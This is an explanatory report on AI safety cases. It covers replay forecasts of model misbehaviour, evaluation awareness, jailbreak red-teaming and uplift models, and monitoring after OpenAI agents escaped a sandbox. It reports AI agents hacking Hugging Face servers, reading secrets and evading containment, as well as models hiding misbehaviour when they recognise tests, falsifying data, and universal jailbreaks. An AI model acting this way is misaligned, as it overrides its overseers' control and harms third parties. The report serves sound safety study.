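The forecast was too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours. Multiplying every forecast by 4 would have given a cautious bound that covered all of them except calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common.

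Calculator hacking is also the method's greatest success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. The replay also detected changes that OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts missed. None of the GPT-5 models produced extremist content on those prompts, although the rate in real use rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The replay predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the difficult prompts did so for 7.

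A developer could instead forecast, with much less work, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but was no better on average under the scoring rule that the team had registered beforehand. Of the 11 categories whose rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate in 8. So it helps when behaviour changes, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

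The predictions for GPT-5.4 were not strictly forecasts. The team registered a first set before the release, then improved the replay software and registered a second set the day before anyone looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured its own method.

Forecasts can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the replay differs from the real product. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users in the replay environment. They compared these answers with GPT-5.4's real ones to measure the error from the environment, and with its replayed answers to GPT-5.2's users to measure the effect of the change in messages. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have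 been a factor of about 2.5.

The comparison works only if the developer keeps its measuring tools the same. OpenAI said in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model, that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software.

### Rare failures and new uses

OpenAI estimates that its replays could measure rates as low as about 1 in 200,000 messages. If 200,000 replayed messages produce no failures of a given kind, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that failure is 1.5 in 100,000. That rate would produce about 15 failures in the coding agent's pilot of one million queries, for which the company needed a failure probability of 10^-8 per query.

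The bound for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is weaker. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 conversations after the release of GPT-5.4 and found nothing new. They concluded, at 95% confidence, that no new kind of misalignment occurred at a rate of 2.86 in 100,000 or more. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assumed that the audit would detect anything that appears at least 10 times. Their evidence for this assumption is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

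A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, and extreme-value forecasts could in principle extend the results to rarer failures. Neither method helps with failures that old conversations cannot trigger. Users who know that a model cannot access their calendar do not ask it to cancel their meetings, so replaying their past messages gives little evidence of what the model would do with that access.

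Replaying much older conversations gives some idea of how prediction error grows as traffic changes. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of forecasts made from WildChat came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for behaviours connected with tool use, which is largely absent from WildChat, so the method is least accurate for the agents that most worry outside researchers. Those researchers can, however, use it without OpenAI's private data.

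### Long tasks with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its commands change files, databases and other systems. The developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the response to each command. This simulator can use the original task record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

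To check how realistic the simulated records were, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no additional information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all the additional information, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic-looking records can still give the wrong failure rate. For example, unexpected tool errors often provoke misbehaviour, so a simulator that produced slightly too few of them could look realistic and make the agent look safer than it is.

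OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A monitor rated each result on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra had 34 results at level 3, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. Neither had any at level 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Zero level 4 results in 54,218 tasks gives a 95% upper bound on their rate of about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks.

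The monitor judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. If the monitor's recall were half as high for Astra as for Sol, the difference between the two models would nearly disappear. OpenAI presents the result as evidence about internal use, where tasks differ from those of outside customers.

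The replay also regenerates only the last turn of each task, so it cannot show how a model's own earlier choices lead to misbehaviour over many hours. OpenAI described failures of this general kind in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). Staff who tried out a model trained for long tasks saw misbehaviour that the existing pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access to the model.

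### Tests that the model recognises

Even if the test contains the right mix of cases, the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is probably the most serious threat to the transport assumption for language models, since a larger or more carefully weighted sample doesn't reduce it. Reactor protection software didn't have this problem because it had no way to distinguish a simulated demand from a real one.

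Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify records as real or test, and they searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

| Measure | Conventional alignment tests | Real traffic |
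|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the record as a test | at least 98.9% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures, which is the best evidence that replay reduces the problem. However, none of these measures directly tests the acting model's awareness of being tested. A separate copy might detect clues that the acting model did not use, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

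The results for Astra are less reassuring. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original records. Because several different models had produced the original records, OpenAI gives more weight to its realism test, in which a judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's own rate in real use would show whether the replay raised its awareness of being tested. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for GPT-5.2 and found replayed and real traffic almost identical on the metagaming measure.

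Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of evaluation awareness in its artificial scenarios. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the second-highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting. Apollo caught Astra falsifying data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But because of this awareness, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way.

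A simple calculation shows how much test awareness could matter. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the tests, never misbehaves in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. The measured failure rate is then 1 − a times the true rate, so the developer has to divide the measured rate by 1 − a to get the true one. The true rate is about twice the measured rate if a is 50.6%, and about 91 times the measured rate if a is 98.9%. This correction assumes that the recognised tests are no more dangerous than the rest, but a test may be recognisable precisely because it offers a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Without that assumption, the developer would have to count every recognised test as a possible failure. For Astra's replay, this would raise the rate of serious misbehaviour from 0.063% to almost 10%.

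Several experiments have tested whether changing a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that models acted covertly more often when this awareness was removed and less often when it was added. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, including by adding type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it believed it was being evaluated. They then added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activations, and it behaved in tests as if it were in use. They knew what the correct result looked like because they had trained the difference into the model. Nobody knows the correct result for a commercial model,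 and the steered model is not quite the one that customers will use.

OpenAI tried a cruder check on Astra by discarding every replayed task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 results than Sol, so awareness stated in their reasoning does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated network. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Forbidding access reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the results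 are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

### How much to loosen a bound

A developer that expects deployment to differ from the test can allow for this in the bound. Let t(x) be the share of test queries that are of type x, d(x) the share in deployment, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on that type. Suppose that no type on which the model can fail is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test. Then

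deployment failure rate = Σ d(x)·f(x) ≤ k · Σ t(x)·f(x) = k × test failure rate

The bound therefore grows by a factor of k. For the coding agent with 10,000 clean trials and a pilot of one million queries, the effect is as follows.

| k | 95% bound per query | Failures the bound allows in the pilot | Clean trials needed to claim at most a 1% chance of any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 300 million |
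| 2.5 | 7.5 in 10,000 | 750 | 750 million |
| 10 | 30 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 3 billion |

The developer has to justify k without knowing which types of query cause failures, because a test with no failures doesn't reveal them. The developer can start from the factor of 2.5 that Williams and colleagues measured for the change in messages, but this is closer to a minimum for k than a maximum. It compares average rates for 20 behaviours between two releases. If a failure rate rises by a factor of 2.5 only because the messages changed, at least one type of failing message has become at least 2.5 times as common, and some may have grown far more.

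Even a large k is hard to justify against attackers. If a trick that defeats the safeguards appears in one message out of 10 million during the test, and someone then publishes it, the trick could soon appear in one out of 10,000, which would require a k of at least 1,000.

No finite k exists for a type of query that never occurs in the test. Suppose the company connects the agent to a new payment system after testing, and 0.1% of the pilot's queries use it. Without other evidence, the company must assume that all of those queries could fail. If nothing else changes, the bound rises from 3 to about 13 in 10,000, and the payment queries account for more than three-quarters of it.

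The factor k covers only changes in the mix of queries. Evaluation awareness changes f(x), the system's behaviour on the same query, so it needs a separate correction. If k is 2.5 and the system recognises half the tests, the simple model above gives a combined factor of 5.

### When a bound expires

A new model version should void the bound at once, because f(x) may have changed for every type of query. Calculator hacking appeared between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which a user might have taken for a minor update. Different versions can also share a product name. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the old names and assessed them separately, while the July versions stayed in use in Codex and another product. A safety case for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have to specify which version it covers. Changes to the system prompt or the monitor should also void the bound if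 the original test depended on them.

The bound doesn't apply to behaviour that new tools and products make possible. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The replayed Codex tasks took place before anyone had used these agents, so the replay doesn't cover them.

When new users arrive, a developer can keep the bound if it can show that their queries stay within the k it assumed. Suppose the safety case assumes a k of 2.5, and database migrations make up 1% of the test. If a new group of customers raises migrations to 4% of traffic, the bound no longer applies, and the developer should run a new test that includes more of them. The developer should always retest when it opens the agent to anonymous users or to business customers whom the replay excluded.

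Traffic changes over time even when the model and product stay the same. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-5.5 system card that its replay estimates reflect a particular point in time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. A safety case therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes that void it.

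*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes a way to detect such drift from production logs. The developer records the initial distribution of the model's responses, then measures how far the current distribution has moved from the initial one or from the previous period's. Where data are scarce, the developer can group similar requests and treat them as equivalent. This is risky because a paraphrase can substantially change the probability of a harmful answer.

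A safety case has to compare current traffic with the traffic in the original test. If a type of request's share of traffic grows by 10% a month, the change from one month to the next never looks alarming, but after ten months that type is 2.6 times as common as in the test, and a bound that assumed a k of 2.5 no longer holds.

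## A safety case for safeguards against misuse

Attackers adapt, which weakens any bound drawn from past traffic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much time an attacker must spend getting past the safeguards, instead of how often the safeguards fail. It considers a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model is incapable of helping. The developer relies on refusal training, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and daily patches against new jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards).

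The top claim is that the safeguarded assistant does not increase expected harm from a class of risks by more than a set threshold. Expected harm might be deaths or dollars of damage per year. Some jailbreaks can succeed without making the claim false, as long as they are too slow or too rare to add much harm. The developer supports it with three smaller claims:

- The assistant can add to this risk only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
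- If the safeguards and procedures stay in place, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective throughout the deployment.

In this safety case, a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The claim that only novices need to be considered is based on expert judgement about the results of capability tests. If the assistant also helped trained specialists, the safety case would not cover them.

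### Measuring the effort of evasion

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to answer these requests. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines and extrapolates these curves.

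Red-teamers keep their accounts during the test because bans would keep interrupting it. Whenever the developer would have banned a red-teamer, it adds time to that person's recorded time instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that testers cannot try.

Patching needs a similar adjustment. During deployment, the developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours, but a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next patch. The evaluation therefore also triggers a patch after every three fulfilled requests, because experts think a novice could benefit from at most three in a day.

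Where the test differs from real misuse, Clymer and colleagues mostly try to make the test easier for the attacker. For example, red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

### The uplift model

The uplift model converts hours of evasion into expected harm. Let a be the number of misuse attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people persist, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Then

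expected harm = a · D · ∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

Clymer and colleagues call f the "willingness to pay" distribution and p the "time-cost" curve. The developer calculates the expected harm without the assistant, with the unsafeguarded assistant, and with the safeguarded one. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm expected without any assistant. (The paper's formula for the harm without an assistant contains the curve for the unsafeguarded one, evidently a misprint.)

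The red team's results go into the curve for the safeguarded assistant. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs an extra time E(r) to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Clymer and colleagues keep their parameter settings on an interactive website, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

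Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. A novice makes three requests a day, and the red team needs a day to evade the safeguards for each request. A day's worth of requests then takes four days, so the chance of success after eight months with safeguards equals the chance after two months without them.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance, unsafeguarded assistant | Chance, safeguarded assistant |
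|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2 months | 25% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 months | 15% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 8 months | 8% | 0.5% | 10% | 1% |
| 16 months | 2% | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Expected damage per year | | $19 million | $430 million | $38 million |

The uplift is $19 million a year, compared with $411 million without safeguards. With a threshold of $25 million, the developer could release the assistant.

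Taken literally, the formula can give a novice with a safeguarded assistant a lower chance of success than a novice with no assistant. A novice can always ignore the assistant, so the developer should use the higher of the two chances.

### Which inputs move the answer

Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the result is.

| Change to the example | Uplift, $ million per year |
|---|---|
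| None | 19 |
| 2% of attempts last 16 months instead of one | 27 |
| Twice as many attempts | 38 |
| Chances of success with the unsafeguarded assistant twice as high | 57 |
| A third of a day of evasion per request instead of a full day | 125 |
| Ten times the damage per success | 190 |
| One month to find a universal jailbreak, then no further evasion | 277 |

The uplift is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage. Evasion time has a steeper effect, since cutting it to a third makes the uplift more than six times as large.

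The last row involves a universal jailbreak, which works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Finding one delays an attempt at the start but doesn't slow it down afterwards. A month's delay deters the least persistent novices and makes little difference to the rest. The developer therefore needs the whole curve of fulfilled requests against time, not just an average. A red team that gave up after three weeks would have recorded no fulfilled requests and might have overestimated the safeguards.

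Of the seven inputs, only the evasion time is measured directly, and the measurements have to be extrapolated. Experts estimate the other six. They use the results of capability tests to estimate the chance of success with the unsafeguarded assistant and the number of requests per day, but they have no tests of the model to help them estimate the number of attempts, the length of attempts, the damage per success or the chance of success without the assistant.

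### Red-teaming of deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published data on the measurable input. Its constitutional classifiers are models trained on synthetic examples to recognise content that a written set of rules forbids. They are used to detect users seeking dangerous information, unlike monitors that track an agent's own actions. The first published version, from 2025, refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computing costs by 23%.

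*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that design and three successors. The last-generation system checks questions and answers separately, while an exchange classifier checks each answer together with its question. The two-stage system screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The production system uses a linear probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activations, as its first stage. This reduces the compute required to 3.5% of what the last-generation system uses.

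Participants in a bounty programme looked for a single strategy that would get a model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk failure when an attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts (95% interval) | Refusals on real traffic |
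|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

The intervals follow from the published counts. The production system has the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure. If the system had failed at the last generation's rate, its red-teamers would have found 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed, since the systems protected different models and the two-stage test used different questions and a different bounty.

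The evidence for the refusal rate is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged one query in 2,000. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the share of legitimate queries refused could be lower.

For the uplift model, the hours spent red-teaming matter more than the number of attempts. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found the one high-risk failure after 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. If red-teamers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is one per 580 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work. They found four such jailbreaks in the last-generation system, which took an average of 27 hours by their own account, and one in the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

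Participants in the bounty for the two-stage system also found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production system could have the same weakness despite its clean result.

Whether 27 hours is a serious obstacle depends mainly on whether the developer learns of the jailbreak and patches it. If the attacker in the example finds a universal jailbreak in 27 hours and gets three requests out of it before the developer patches it, each day's worth of requests takes about 4.4 working days, and the uplift is no higher than the original $19 million. If the developer never patches it, the 27 hours are a one-time delay of less than a week, and the uplift stays above $370 million.

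### Whether red-teamers resemble attackers

The safety case requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than novice attackers, and to have strong incentives and at least the same resources. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors who have a record of evading safeguards and hold no shares in the developer. The contractors would earn a wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and the developer would drop those who perform much worse than the others. A public bounty that pays participants only for fulfilled requests would add variety.

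Experiments by FAR.AI, a research organisation, show how much an attacker's skill matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts on four models. It counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations and 46% of the expert ones were universal. For Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%. A developer that relied on unskilled testing of these models would have underestimated the share of universal combinations by a factor of 12 to 26.

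Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the model's responses, and these attacks are often more powerful. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, GPT-5.6 Sol does have a universal jailbreak that elicited help with cyberattacks.

A red team that is better than the average novice may still be weaker than the best of the many thousands of people who try the model after release. One of them can publish a jailbreak, which every novice can then use for free. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this, so they want the red team to keep working after release, search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and have the resources to buy them. The developer would also buy any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay.

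This works only for jailbreaks that someone uses, sells or publishes. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that attackers may hold theirs back until more capable models make them worth using, much as hackers stockpile undisclosed software flaws. Meanwhile, the developer's estimate of risk would stay low, and several jailbreaks could appear at once after a new release.

The assistant also has to behave the same way in the evaluation as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and that a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm. Models now often recognise tests, so the safety case has to rely more on the argument about goals.

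### Repair before the risk passes the limit

To keep the claim true after release, the developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, continues the safeguard evaluation throughout the deployment, and corrects any dangerous trend within one month. It can do so by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

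The one-month repair time is an arbitrary figure that Clymer and colleagues test with a simulation. Novices start attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards. The risk then rises gradually, because an attempt takes time even with full access to the assistant. In their example run, the risk passed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a one-month repair would be fast enough.

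However, those three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the month for repairs in the claim begins only when the developer identifies the rising risk. A developer that took more than two months to notice the risk would be too late. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but a widely shared jailbreak could well lead to more attempts.

The time available for repairs also depends on how close the risk was to the threshold at the start. If all safeguards failed in the invented example, the uplift would climb from $19 million towards $411 million a year. A steady climb over twelve months would add about $33 million each month and pass the $25 million threshold within a week. To have a month for repairs, the developer would need a threshold of at least $52 million or much stronger safeguards at the start. The safety case also requires the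 risk forecast one month ahead to be under the threshold, so a deployment can be under it on release day and still fail.

A real repair took place in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect the cut-off, lost access that evening. Bove (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access.

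By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within hours and train a new classifier in under three weeks. It is weaker evidence that the developer would act on its own, since outsiders found the problem and a government order forced the suspension. Anthropic disputes that the technique was dangerous, because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

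That dispute was partly about how to judge a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it would begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. The scale helps to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't estimate expected harm, so it can't be used to work out how long the developer has before the risk passes a threshold.

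For some kinds of harm, no repair would be fast enough. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a response that took a month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem and say their safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do great damage.

### Estimates that span orders of magnitude

Suppose experts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction about both the number of attempts and the damage per success. The $19 million uplift in the example could then be anything from $190,000 to $1.9 billion, so the estimate would do little to show whether the uplift is below a $25 million threshold. Structured methods of eliciting expert judgement can make such estimates more disciplined, but some uncertainty would remain.

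Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest conservative choices for doubtful inputs, but warn that too many would be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

Their model also assumes the number of attempts is the same whether or not the assistant is available. Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, drop that assumption in nine models of cyberattacks. They break each attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. This is more realistic, but it requires experts to estimate more quantities.

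Subtracting existing risk also lets a developer pass with weaker safeguards if a competitor's model already gives novices the same help, because the new assistant then adds little risk. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 with about $58. Several developers could each stay within their own threshold while the total risk kept growing.

Some conclusions hold even when the estimates are poor. In the example, the safeguards remove 95% of the added risk whatever the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both cancel out of the comparison. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the assistant saves, the uplift is zero however much damage a success would cause. Clymer and colleagues note that experts might be able to judge such a case without any quantitative model.

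The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as setting thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness. Such a threshold is easier to set here because uplift falls steeply as evasion time increases. In the example, about one day of evasion per request keeps the uplift under $25 million. Two and a third days would be enough even if the damage per success were ten times higher, because using the assistant would be slower than working without it. A tenfold error in damage per success, the least certain input, therefore changes the required evasion time by a factor of less than two and a half. This holds only while each new request takes the attacker additional time, so the developer must keep finding and patching universal jailbreaks.

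## OpenAI's monitoring and shutdown of agents in 2026

The misuse safety case deals with people who want to cause harm, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without being asked to. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might hold answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. METR, a research organisation that examined the incident, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another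 and 700 that took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the agents ran without the usual safeguards, on a system that nobody monitored by default, because OpenAI had assumed that the sandbox would hold. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared service that had one. Because OpenAI had relied on the sandbox instead of monitoring the agents, it had neither safeguard when that assumption proved wrong.

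The test conditions also made misbehaviour much more likely. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the rate of such break-ins more than a hundredfold. A failure rate measured on the product would have been far too low for the test environment, so a safety case for the product could not have covered the tests.

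### Alerts that did not stop the agents

On 27 June, one of OpenAI's ordinary security tools raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw.

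Both alerts would count as successes in a measurement of recall. The recovery procedure failed because it let the run continue the first time and left another way out the second time.

The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a cloud store and took control of an underlying machine. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down the research model's whole family, but they then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

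### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines under which a company would write a structured safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, which means checking the training tasks for flaws and penalising attempts to exploit them. They should also track how often the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block the run.
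- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and the surrounding infrastructure, using versions of the model from the training run itself. They should store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** A live monitor with high recall should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the safety case and that each be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. This rule would have made little difference on 27 June, because people responded to the alert and judged that the run could continue.

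OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Neither The Indian Express nor IT之家 reports a failure bound, a minimum recall or a length for the "set time". If the guidelines contain no such numbers, a manager with a veto has to judge what counts as high recall. The assessors of Sizewell B, by contrast, could check a test of 5,000 demands against a required failure probability of 10^-3.

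The guidelines are also narrow in scope, covering reinforcement learning but not the use of a model by staff or customers. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, which a safety case limited to training might not cover. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of its current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers.

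### Detection and response times

OpenAI's monitoring plans contain numbers, unlike the reported guidelines. In August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

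OpenAI described the expanded system in a post on 29 October, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises. Simple classifiers first scan the model's internal activity. A second model then reads the conversations they flag, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. If the second model also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

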